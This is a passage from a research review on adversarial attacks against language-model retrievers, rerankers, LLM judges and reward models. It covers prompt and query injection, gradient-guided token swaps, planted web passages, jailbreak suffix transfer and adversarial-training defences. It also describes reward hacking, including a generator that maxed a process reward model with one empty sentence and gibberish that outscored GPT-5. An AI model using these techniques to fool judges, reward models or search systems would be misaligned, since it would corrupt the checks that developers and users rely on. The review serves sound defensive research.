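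Results also vary greatly with the queries. When Tamber and Lin inserted the query once at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked that passage first 4% of the time for the 2019 TREC queries, 75% for questions about finance, 85% for scientific claims and 99% for claims about climate change. They point out that the last two sets consist of claims to be verified, which may explain the high rates there but not the rate for finance questions. Changing the queries affected this reranker's failure rate more than changing the role did on the TREC queries. Llama 3.1, the judge they tested on these datasets, was also weaker on claims, giving one of the top two grades to 25% of the altered passages for scientific claims.

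GPT-4o seems to resist inserted queries in passages on other subjects, but not in passages that are already close to an answer. When Tamber and Lin put the query at the beginning of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the grade rose to 3 in 46% of cases and fell in about 6%.

### Newer judges

Unlike GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, some newer models are affected by inserted queries. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, and measured how often each rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had. Inserting English phrases from the query raised this rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower starting rates, 19% and 23%, which would make the increases larger.) Translating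 the phrases into seven other languages, including Arabic, Irish and Swahili, gave rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 36% for Qwen3.

Open instructions to the judge were more effective. In English, they raised the rate to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen3. GPT-OSS was less affected than Qwen3 by query phrases but more affected by English instructions.

These figures conflict with GPT-4o's near-zero rates less than they appear to, because the two studies counted different errors. Tamber and Lin counted only high grades, while Vo and colleagues counted any overestimate. Vo and colleagues' judges overrated about a quarter of the passages even without an attack, so the relevant measure is the increase, which was 5 and 12 percentage points. These increases are modest, but they show that not all generators used as judges resist inserted queries.

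There is less evidence on sentence injection in newer judges. Tamber and colleagues give one example, in which GPT 5.1, with its reasoning set to high, gave the top grade to a passage about heart disease that opened with a violent command, but a single case can't show how often this happens. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found no consistent improvement in how well they judge relevance. With one prompting method, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as human assessors 56% of the time on the 2019 queries, compared with 36% for GPT-5 Mini. With another, the newer model did better, at 45% against 39%. The study did not test attacks, but its results are a reason not to assume that newer judges are more reliable.

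### Why word swaps seemed to fail

The results on reward models conflict with an earlier study. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and concluded that such attacks usually don't work on reward models. Tamber and colleagues also swapped words, using a masked language model to propose replacements, and succeeded 99.3% of the time.

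Bukharin and colleagues suggest that TextFooler fails because it was designed to attack weaker models such as BERT and does not account for reward models learning from pairs of responses. Their figures suggest a different explanation. The table gives TextFooler's success rate according to each judge.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 20% | 56% | 2% |
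| Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 38% | 2% |

An attack succeeds in this study if the reward model scores the edited response higher than the original but the judge prefers the original. The reward model's scores don't depend on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the attacks on the Skywork model as successes, so the reward model must have scored the edited response higher in at least 56% of the pairs. Llama's figure is only 2% because Llama rarely preferred the original in those pairs. The human figure comes from a separate sample, but the same reasoning probably applies to it.

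Replacing a few words with synonyms usually leaves a response about as good as before, so people often have no reason to prefer the original. This is supported by a simulated experiment in the same paper, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for true quality. TextFooler succeeded on 19% of new prompts, but never under a stricter rule that also required the edited response to be much worse than an ordinary one.

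Tamber and colleagues start from a response that people had already rejected, so the edit doesn't need to make it worse. In effect, Bukharin and colleagues test whether word swaps can damage a response while raising its reward, and Tamber and colleagues test whether word swaps can hide that a response was already bad. The same model can easily resist the first attack and fail on the second.

The attacks also differ in how many candidates they can try. Bukharin and colleagues generated 100 edited versions of each response according to their appendix, or 50 according to the main text, and kept the one that raised the reward most. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 candidates, with each step building on the last, so changes accumulate. Their masked-model attack on the reward model took 49 steps on average, or about 12,400 candidates. When they allowed at most 8,192 candidates, still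 far more than 100, their string-edit attack on the retriever succeeded 72% of the time instead of 99.7%.

Model size could also be a factor. The smallest of the three large reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked has nine times as many parameters as the one that Tamber and colleagues trained. The Skywork results show no steady benefit from size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but they can't rule one out at 70 or 340 billion. Running the longer search against those larger models would test this.

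Both rates are valid, but neither alone shows how often word swaps fool reward models. The low human figures understate how easily synonyms can raise a reward. The 99.3% figure probably overstates how often a response that is still bad wins, since some of the edited responses may have improved.

### Gibberish with a high reward

That last doubt does not arise if the winning text is meaningless. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search for such text with a method called TOMPA. An attacking generator writes a response to a prompt. A fixed rule then replaces each token with another, turning the response into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to raise that score. The attacker needs only the scores, not a rejected response to start from.

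They tried two codes. One treats Qwen token numbers as Llama token numbers, or the other way round. The other shuffles the vocabulary at random. After training on prompts from 10,000 real user conversations, they tested the attack on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared the rewards with those for GPT-5's answers.

One of their targets was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model from the table above, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers earned an average reward of 17.5. The gibberish averaged 33.6 with the first code and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of cases. With the second code, it averaged 43.8 and outscored GPT-5's answer in 100% of cases. On a Skywork model of the same size built on Qwen3, the rates were 97.9% with the first code and 92.9% with the second.

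Strange text alone doesn't produce this effect. Random token sequences earned an average of −3.4 from the Llama-based model and never beat GPT-5. With the shuffled vocabulary, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time before training. The reward model gives low scores to most gibberish, but an optimiser can find specific patterns that it scores above any normal answer.

The patterns can also depend on length. With the first code, the Llama-based model gave the first 1,792 tokens of a response an average reward of about 7, well below GPT-5's, but gave the full 2,048 tokens more than 30. Someone who tested only shorter extracts would have missed the problem, although an attack trained on shorter responses might find other patterns.

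RLHF is unlikely to end in text like this. A generator in training writes its responses directly instead of through a code, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages gibberish. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no such penalty. Their result is better read as a measurement of how far a reward model's score can diverge from quality. Bukharin and colleagues had earlier found milder examples using a generator that wrote without a code. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the largest Nemotron model gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

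### Reward models that grade each step

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of the response as a whole, and developers use them to train and guide generators on mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with several kinds of attack and found that each model resisted some attacks better than others.

The study first tested simple changes to written solutions. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier barely affected the scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models, as it should. Adding a false assumption should lower the score a great deal, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model. The study also paired solutions with the wrong question. According to its main text, Skywork reliably detected the mismatch and Qwen largely did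 not, but the average scores in its appendix fell more for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20), so this comparison is hard to interpret.

Next they used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems, and tested the same tokens on solutions to other problems. The average score from the smallest model, Skywork with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.31 to 0.92. For the larger Skywork model, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and for the Qwen model it fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25. Each average covers just eight solutions, but the contrast is large. The Qwen model may be more resistant because it gives a solution the score of its worst step, so the added tokens have to avoid lowering the score of any step. Skywork uses the score of the last step.

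By this test, the Qwen model looks robust. Tiwari and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small generator to raise the Qwen model's score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached the maximum and the generator's accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so this sentence received full marks because it contains no error. The same scoring rule may have blocked the gradient attack.

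Training against the smaller Skywork model failed less abruptly. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence that the reward model was at fault, because the problems are very hard for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and it might have failed even with a perfect reward model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore had the trained generator's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from wording.

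A shared set of attacks can therefore mislead if it includes too few methods. These three models fill the same role, but their robustness ranking changes with the attack method. A developer who ran only the gradient-guided attack would have chosen the Qwen model with some confidence.

### Generators

Tamber and colleagues give examples of attacks on generators but no success rates. Besides the GPT 5.1 example, they forced three one-word answers from Gemma 3. These examples show that edits, gradient-guided swaps and masked-model swaps each worked on a generator at least once, but not whether generators are easier or harder to attack than the other roles.

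Other researchers have studied generators at length. Gradient-guided search worked on GPT-2 in 2019 and on chatbots in 2023, so this family of attacks clearly recurs. Attack success rates are harder to compare with those for text scoring models, because researchers studying chatbots usually have to decide whether a response is harmful.

The comparison is easier when a generator grades texts or chooses between them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that short phrases added to a text can reliably raise its grade, whatever its quality. In one of the studies it covers, a plain instruction to the judge worked better than a more elaborate attack on every model tested. Attackers who could alter the judge's own instructions did an average of 15 percentage points better than those who could alter only the text, but someone who plants a web page can't alter those instructions.

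*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a design close to the ordering test. A generator first picks the most relevant of two or more passages. The researchers then add an instruction to a passage it did not pick, for example one that redefines what counts as relevant, and ask again. The attack succeeds if the generator now picks that passage, so measuring success doesn't require judging whether an answer is harmful.

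## Does a text that fools one component fool another?

In most of the attacks so far, researchers ran a new search against each model and got a different text each time. Someone who plants a page on the web can't do that, because the same page has to fool every model. How easy that is depends heavily on the kind of text.

### The same passages in three roles

In an appendix to their study of content injection, Tamber and Lin gave the same altered passages to a retriever (BGE-large), a reranker (MonoT5-large) and GPT-4o as a judge, and recorded which passages fooled which models. They counted a passage as fooling a model only if it ranked first or received the judge's highest grade. For sentence injection, they started from answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

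With query and keyword injection, a significant number of passages fooled both the retriever and the reranker, but very few fooled GPT-4o. With sentence injection, a large number of passages fooled GPT-4o, and many of these also fooled one or both of the other models. Every combination occurred, from passages that fooled only one model to those that fooled all three.

Some of this overlap would arise by chance. When the attacker inserts the query three times at the start of a random passage, that passage ranks first 12.0% of the time with BGE-large and 27.2% with MonoT5-large. About 3.3% of passages would fool both models if their failures were unrelated, and 12% would if every passage that fooled the retriever also fooled the reranker. Tamber and Lin describe the overlap without comparing it to a chance level, so it is hard to tell where it falls between these two figures. With sentence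 injection, GPT-4o gives top marks to almost any generated answer with an unrelated sentence in front, so it would share nearly all of the retriever's failures even if the two models' failures were unrelated.

Nobody had optimised these passages for any of the three models. The comparison therefore shows that the models share some weaknesses, which is enough for a spammer to exploit, but it doesn't show whether a text tailored to one model would also fool the others.

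Passages that are already close to an answer are the most likely to fool all three models. Tamber and Lin put the query in front of the passage that each search model ranked fifth. This moved the passage to first place 54.6% of the time with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large, and GPT-4o was vulnerable to the same trick. But each model had its own set of starting passages, so these figures don't show how often a single passage would fool all three.

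The appendix did not include a reward model, and Tamber and colleagues, who did attack one, ran a separate search for each role.

### Passages made for one retriever

Passages optimised to fool one retriever transfer poorly to others. When Zhong and colleagues planted 50 passages optimised for Contriever, at least one reached the top 20 for 99% of new questions. The success rate of such passages was below 0.5% on Contriever-ms, which is the same model after further training on Bing queries, and zero on retrievers from other families and on the keyword method BM25. But Contriever-ms was also vulnerable to direct attack, and 50 new passages optimised against it succeeded on 81% of the same set of questions.

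*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) reports slightly more transfer with a different kind of attack, which plants a single document that should come up only when a query mentions a chosen name, such as a brand. A document optimised for Contriever reached the top five 16% of the time with Contriever-ms, but never with the retrievers DPR and ANCE. Documents optimised for Contriever-ms itself reached the top five for 52% to 93% of queries, depending on the name.

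Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked ChatRTX, an Nvidia application that answers questions using a user's own files, without knowing which retriever it used. ChatRTX retrieved documents optimised on Contriever for queries containing the chosen word, in one test on a small collection about gaming and in another on roughly 50,000 emails. They show a handful of examples and give no success rate. The attack may have worked because ChatRTX's retriever is closely related to Contriever, or because some retrievers are more vulnerable to such text than DPR and ANCE are.

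Both teams found that their passages also worked well on other collections with the same retriever. Zhong and colleagues reported success rates between about 70% and 100%. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found little transfer. Their passages succeeded on up to 30% of queries from the dataset they were made for, but on at most 1.8% from any other. They used a different attack and a different retriever, GTR-base. Both earlier teams had used Contriever, whose sensitivity to vector length helps an attacker with many kinds of queries at once. The strong transfer between datasets may therefore be largely a peculiarity of Contriever.

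Wang and colleagues' attack, DIGA, needs no gradients. It relies on the observations that, in dense retrievers, changing the order of a text's words barely affects its vector and a few distinctive words largely determine the vector's direction. DIGA starts with 100 random word lists in which distinctive words are more common. In each of 200 rounds, it keeps the lists whose vectors are closest to the average vector of the target queries, swaps the tails of pairs of lists, and replaces some words, mostly the less distinctive ones.

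Wang and colleagues made 50 passages for GTR-base with each of three methods and planted them in a medical collection. Vec2Text, the third method, uses a model trained to reconstruct a text from its vector, so its output reads more naturally. The table shows how often at least one of the passages reached the top 20.

| Method | GTR-base (the target) | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
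| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The most effective attack on the target was the only one that didn't transfer at all. Wang and colleagues describe DIGA's transfer to BM25 as excellent and credit it to words that the passages share with the queries. "Excellent" overstates a rate of 2.9%, particularly in a collection of only about 3,600 documents. Fifty documents picked at random from it would include at least one of the top 20 for about 24% of queries, which is a higher rate than any set of transferred passages achieved.

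Readable passages about the right subject transfer far better. Qian's edited search results, for example, usually reached the top ten even on retrievers they weren't made for.

### Responses made for one reward model

The main evidence on reward models comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who took the responses that fooled each of three large models and tested them on the other two. Responses made for the Skywork model transferred weakly, and responses did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, which have 70 and 340 billion parameters. Each model also had its own weakness. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron could give a high reward to a long response with gibberish in the middle.

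However, the method favours texts that don't transfer. It trains a generator to write responses that raise

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the reward from the target model, $R_2$ is the reward from a second model, and $\lambda$ is 8, 10 or 12. The response must also earn an above-average reward from the target. Take $\lambda=10$. A response that gets 2 from the target and 1 from the second model is worth $2-10=-8$ to the attacker. One that gets 1 and −1 is worth $1+10=11$, so training favours the response on which the two models disagree.

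When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, they selected for responses that the second model, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored badly. It is therefore unsurprising that those responses didn't fool the smaller model. Their attack on the smaller model is a fairer test of transfer, because the second model there was a different one that Nvidia used in-house. The responses from that attack didn't fool the larger Nemotron either. The two Nemotrons share a developer, but one started from Llama 3.1 and the other from a separate Nvidia model.

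Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors reward models share. Results on ensembles give a rough hint. Several teams have trained a generator against the combined score of several reward models, which Bukharin and colleagues say can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. Shared errors would explain this, since averaging only cancels errors the models don't share, but so would a single model whose error is large enough to pull up the average.

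Adversarial inputs can also transfer between models that use different scoring formats. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) took inputs discovered on a small Llama judge that answers yes or no and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter scoring model, also built on Llama. The share of rejected responses that received high scores rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

### Prompts made for one generator

The idea that one adversarial text might work on many models is best known from chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues called their 2023 attacks universal and transferable, but later results vary too much for an average to be informative.

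In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied 16 models that accept both images and text. They used a version of GCG to optimise a string against two models at a time, then tested it on the other 14 without images. The same string could succeed on every request to one of these 14 models and fail on every request to another.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models. They consider transfer well established, but found that it depends on the model, the request and the suffix. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made for a small Llama 3.2 model also worked better on a Qwen model than the other way round.

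Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one. But when they tested each model's own strings on new requests, Qwen was also the most easily fooled. A model that many different strings can fool will also be fooled by many strings made for other models, so a high transfer rate may reflect the target's general weakness more than any similarity between the two models. GPT-4o's near-total failure on generated passages creates the same problem in the comparison across roles.

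Chaudhari and colleagues' results let us separate the effect of the optimised string from that of the rest of the text. Their planted document combines a string for the retriever, a string for the generator and a command in plain English. In one experiment, the command told the generator to be hostile about Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox. Two 7-billion-parameter generators, Vicuna and Gemma, often ignored the command on its own, so Chaudhari and colleagues optimised a string for each and tested both strings on both models. The table shows success rates averaged over the three names.

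| Generator | Command alone | With its own string | With the other model's string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 47.5% | 86.2% | 32.9% |
| Gemma | 44.0% | 83.1% | 40.0% |

The string added about 39 percentage points on the model it was made for. On Gemma, the other model, it was slightly worse on average than no string, although it helped slightly for LeBron James. Each figure rests on only 25 queries per name, repeated three times, so Gemma's small drop may be noise, but the loss of the 39-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

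Llama 3, by contrast, gave hostile responses 85% to 96% of the time whichever string the document contained, about the same rate as with the command alone. Chaudhari and colleagues present these figures as evidence that their attack transfers between generators, and it does, but apparently because different generators follow the same English command.

The tests on commercial models used the command alone, which this time told the generator to say that it didn't know the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 51% to 68% of queries and GPT-4 for 11% to 25%. Even these rates may overstate the effect, because the four open generators declined to answer 7% to 57% of such queries without an attack.

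### What makes a text transfer

Gupta and colleagues explain transfer by asking where the attack takes place. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its score as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model uses the same vectors in a different coordinate system, which a matrix $Q$ describes:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w$$

The matrices cancel, so $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The two models give every input the same score, so any text that fools one also fools the other.

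Now suppose the attacker leaves the text alone and adds a vector $\delta$ to the model's internal vector. The first model's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second model's changes by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Its average size, relative to the strongest possible change in the first model, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

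where $H$ is the number of entries in the vector. With 1,024 entries, that is 2.5%.

Experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel changes made to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as often, while changes to its internal vectors mostly didn't. They then attacked language models by placing 80 optimised vectors, which correspond to no words, in front of the prompt. These attacks also largely failed on other models, except where the models' internal vectors were closely aligned.

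Contriever's gibberish passages failed on its own descendant, although by this reasoning they should have had a chance of transferring, because every model can process text. The reasoning probably fails because it assumes that the two models agree on *every* input. Training makes models agree on the sort of text they are trained on but does little to make them agree on meaningless strings, and a gradient-guided search finds strings that one particular model scores absurdly high. A little further training can shift those high scores to other strings while leaving the ranking of ordinary passages much as it was. Fluent passages resemble the training text, so models still agree on them. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the failure of gradient-guided passages, the wide transfer of the English command and the partial success of Qian's edited passages.

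The strings may also mean something to the model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that an optimised trigger lies close, in the model's internal space, to the offensive text the attacker wants it to produce. The paper hypothesises that the model processes the trigger as if it were a meaningful sentence and continues from there. If two models processed a string as having the same meaning, it would work on both. This might explain why some chatbot attacks transfer so well, but the paper left transfer as an open problem.

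Ball and colleagues looked inside the models for signs that a string will transfer. They averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as its refusal direction, $\mathbf{v}$. Earlier work had shown that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model refuse less. A string's push is

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{request}}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{request + string}}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

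where $\mathbf{a}$ is the internal vector for the text in question. If adding the string lowers the product from 5 to 1, the push is 4. Strings with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that activated the refusal direction less strongly to begin with were easier targets. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered little, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in transfer between them. These measurements concern refusal, so they have no obvious counterpart in a retriever, which never refuses anything.

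A shared tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might also help an attack transfer, because a model that splits the string differently never receives the sequence of tokens that the attacker optimised. It isn't enough, though, since Contriever and Contriever-ms have the same one. Nor is it strictly necessary, since strings made for open models have worked on commercial chatbots that split text in other ways.

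The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. Ball and colleagues cite a theory from image research that different models tend to learn the same fragile cues and so are vulnerable to the same attacks. Something similar could explain why the retriever and the reranker share so many failures on query injection. Both learn from queries paired with relevant passages, and in such data a passage that repeats the query's words is usually relevant. GPT-4o, whose training was much broader, mostly resisted these passages.

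### Components built from the same base model

The evidence on whether attacks transfer better between models with a shared base is mixed. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with 16 models, strings seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the attacked ones, while sharing the same image component made little or no difference. The transfer from the small Llama judge to the larger scoring model is consistent with this, but without a comparable model from another family, we can't tell whether their common origin was the reason. But almost nothing transferred between Contriever and Contriever-ms, even though they are more closely related than any of these models.

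The question matters because developers increasingly build several components from one model. Examples include the Qwen3 retrievers and rerankers, and Yin and colleagues' shopping assistant. Tamber and colleagues also started the reward model and the generator from the same Llama model in their RLHF experiments.

Their comparison of attacks across roles can't show whether this is risky, because its retriever, reranker and reward model came from three different families. A better test would optimise passages against a Qwen3 retriever and then give them to two rerankers of similar size and quality, one built on Qwen3 and one not. It should also include the same passages before optimisation, because otherwise a weak reranker would look like one that shares the retriever's errors. This baseline is needed because, in the Joint-GCG experiments, most of the attack's success on other generators didn't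 depend on the optimisation.

In RLHF, a shared base model could also distort the evaluation. If the judge that compares the finished generators makes the same errors as the reward model, responses that exploit those errors will look like real improvements. Tamber and colleagues reduced this risk by using Gemini 3 Flash, which comes from a different model family, to judge generators trained from Llama.

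A search company could likewise choose its retriever and reranker from different model families. The evidence from retrievers suggests this should stop most gibberish optimised against only one model, though an attacker with access to both could optimise a passage against them together. Using different families would help much less against a well-written page containing an advertisement, because that page isn't tailored to either model.

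## Does a defence carry over to other attacks and other roles?

Choosing components from different model families makes it harder for one text to fool them all, but doesn't make any single component more robust. Adversarial training instead hardens the components themselves. Its value depends on how well the protection carries over to other attacks and other roles, because nobody can train against every attack, and a product with several language models may need a separate round of training for each.

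### Penalising a rise in score

Tamber and colleagues compare five kinds of adversarial training, each of which adds a term to the ordinary ranking loss. Two of them apply the squared penalty on score rises to string edits and gradient-guided swaps. If $t'$ is a copy of a text $t$ with one edit or swap, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}}+w\,\max\big(0,\;s(q,t')-s(q,t)\big)^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. Suppose the passage about trees scores 0.31 for the caffeine query, and a typo raises it to 0.41. The squared rise is 0.01, so with $w=2$ the typo adds 0.02 to the loss. A typo that raises the score to 0.33 adds only 0.0008, and one that lowers it adds nothing. The model therefore learns most from the edits that fool it worst.

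Injection training applies the same penalty to copies with an unrelated sentence inserted. Retrievers and rerankers also train on irrelevant passages that contain the query, with a more lenient penalty:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(q,\,t^-\!\oplus q)-s(q,t^+)\big)^2$$

Here the inserted query may raise the trees passage's score, as long as that score stays below a relevant passage's. If the relevant passage scores 0.82, a rise from 0.31 to 0.70 adds no penalty. A rise to 0.92 exceeds the relevant passage's score by 0.10, so the squared term is again 0.01.

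PGD, the fourth method, shifts the token embeddings $\mathbf{e}$ by a small vector $\boldsymbol\delta$. The procedure starts with a random shift of length at most $\epsilon$, takes one step along the gradient in the direction that makes the ranking loss worse, and shortens the result if it has become longer than $\epsilon$. Training then minimises the loss with and without the shift:

$$L_{\text{rank}}(\mathbf{e})+L_{\text{rank}}(\mathbf{e}+\boldsymbol\delta)$$

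An attacker could not submit such an input, because the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any words. The hope is that a model that ranks correctly despite any small shift will also withstand real edits. The shift applies to queries and prompts as well as passages and responses.

The fifth method uses a language model to paraphrase each text and penalises the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. Unlike the first penalty, this one also applies when the altered text scores lower than the original.

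Finally, Tamber and colleagues combine string edits, gradient-guided swaps, injection and PGD in training. They leave out paraphrasing because it had helped little. They apply PGD to every text but, to save computation, only one of the other three alterations, chosen at random. The combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 processor for the retriever, 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker and 9 hours on four for the reward model.

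Each method has a low, a medium and a high strength. The medium strength gave the lowest loss on held-out examples, so it favours good ranking over maximum robustness.

### From one attack to another

The table shows how the reranker performed after each kind of training at medium strength. The first three columns give the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512, so higher is better. The last two give the share of injections that succeeded.

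| Training of the reranker | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| String edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
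| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Tamber and colleagues found that training a reranker on string edits made gradient-guided swaps about 70% slower, and that training on gradient-guided swaps slowed string edits by a similar amount. Both also slowed masked-model swaps, which neither kind of training had included, but neither gave useful protection against inserted sentences. Injection training nearly eliminated successful injections but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits and swaps. That last effect is small, and they trained only one model per setting, but it appeared at all three strengths, so it probably isn't due to chance.

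A reward model gained more from the same treatment:

| Training of the reward model | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| String edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Injection | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
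| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Here injection training helped against all three kinds of edits and swaps, and helped more than PGD did. Tamber and colleagues don't explain why the reward model and the reranker differ. The reward model's injection training used only inserted sentences, while the reranker's also used inserted queries. The two models also differ in size, base model and ordinary training data.

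The retriever gained least. Combined training raised the average number of steps that string-edit attacks needed from 63 to 163 and cut successful sentence injections from 31.2% to 10.4%. Gradient-guided swaps still succeeded every time, but took 24 steps instead of 16. Oddly, training on string edits protected the retriever from gradient-guided swaps better than training on the swaps themselves. The swaps took 20 steps rather than 18, and 24 rather than 22 at high strength. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer doesn't always need to train on a white-box attack to get some protection from one.

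PGD training at either low or high strength nearly doubled the rate at which sentence injection succeeded against the reward model, to about 4%. The table makes PGD seem harmless because it shows only medium strength, where the rate was 1.99%. Tamber and colleagues therefore also calculated rank correlations between training strength and robustness, where 1 means that the two always rise together and −1 that one always falls as the other rises. For the reranker, the correlation between the strength of string-edit training and the success rate of sentence injection was 0.32, so stronger training tended to go with more successful injections. For injection training, the correlation was −0.76.

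The division makes sense because injection exploits a different failure from word corruption. A model trained to resist one kind of corrupted word may well resist another, but training on typos doesn't teach it to score a text lower for containing irrelevant material.

Combined training was usually the best choice at medium strength, although a specialised method sometimes did better against its own attack. It is less clear whether combined training is best overall, because the attack results for combined models cover only medium strength. For the reward model, high-strength training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rate of those swaps to 42.0%, compared with 64.7% for the combined model, and the success rate of string edits to 30.3%, compared with 62.7%. Masked-model swaps succeeded at least 89% of the time against every reward model, though some of those swaps probably counted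 as successes only because they had improved the response.

### Ordinary ranking quality

Hardening mostly didn't reduce accuracy on normal inputs here, although it usually does. At medium strength, all six hardened rerankers and five of the six hardened retrievers ranked ordinary passages at least as well on average as the original models, but only two of the six reward models did. The largest loss in any role was 0.6 points out of 100.

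PGD often improved quality the most, and earlier work had also found that shifted embeddings can make language models better at their tasks. At high strength, PGD raised the reranker's average over 12 search datasets from 61.5 to 62.8, the best result for any reranker. But this reranker was more vulnerable to query injection than the original, at 4.86% against 3.08%. PGD can therefore be a reasonable choice for improving search results without making them safer.

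An average can also hide losses on individual datasets. High-strength PGD raised the retriever's average slightly, from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5. That drop would make a product noticeably worse for users who ask that kind of question.

### A small search and a large one

Tamber and colleagues show that these defences are easy to overrate. They used string edits to attack two retrievers, one without adversarial training and one with high-strength training on string edits, and varied only the size of the search.

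| Retriever | Up to 8,192 candidates | Up to 131,072 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on string edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training seems to prevent 87% of successful attacks with the small search, but it prevents 22% with the large one. If a paper reported only one column, the same model's defence would look strong or weak depending on which column it was.

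The number of steps is a steadier measure. The large search took 263 steps on average against the hardened retriever, up from 63. Successful attacks alone took about 193 steps, or roughly 49,000 scores each. Training made the attack take several times as many steps but did not make it impossible. That is useful against an attacker who pays for each attempt, but much less useful against a generator in RLHF, which receives hundreds of thousands of scores during normal training.

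### Moving a recipe and moving a model

Tamber and colleagues used the same training recipe in every role, but they hardened each model separately and never tested whether hardening one makes another more robust.

Even the recipe needed different settings each time. These are the medium strengths:

| | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for string edits | 65,536 | 2 | 0.5 |
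| Weight for gradient-guided swaps | 512 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight for injection | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| Largest PGD shift ($\epsilon$) | 1/256 | 1/512 | 1/8,192 |

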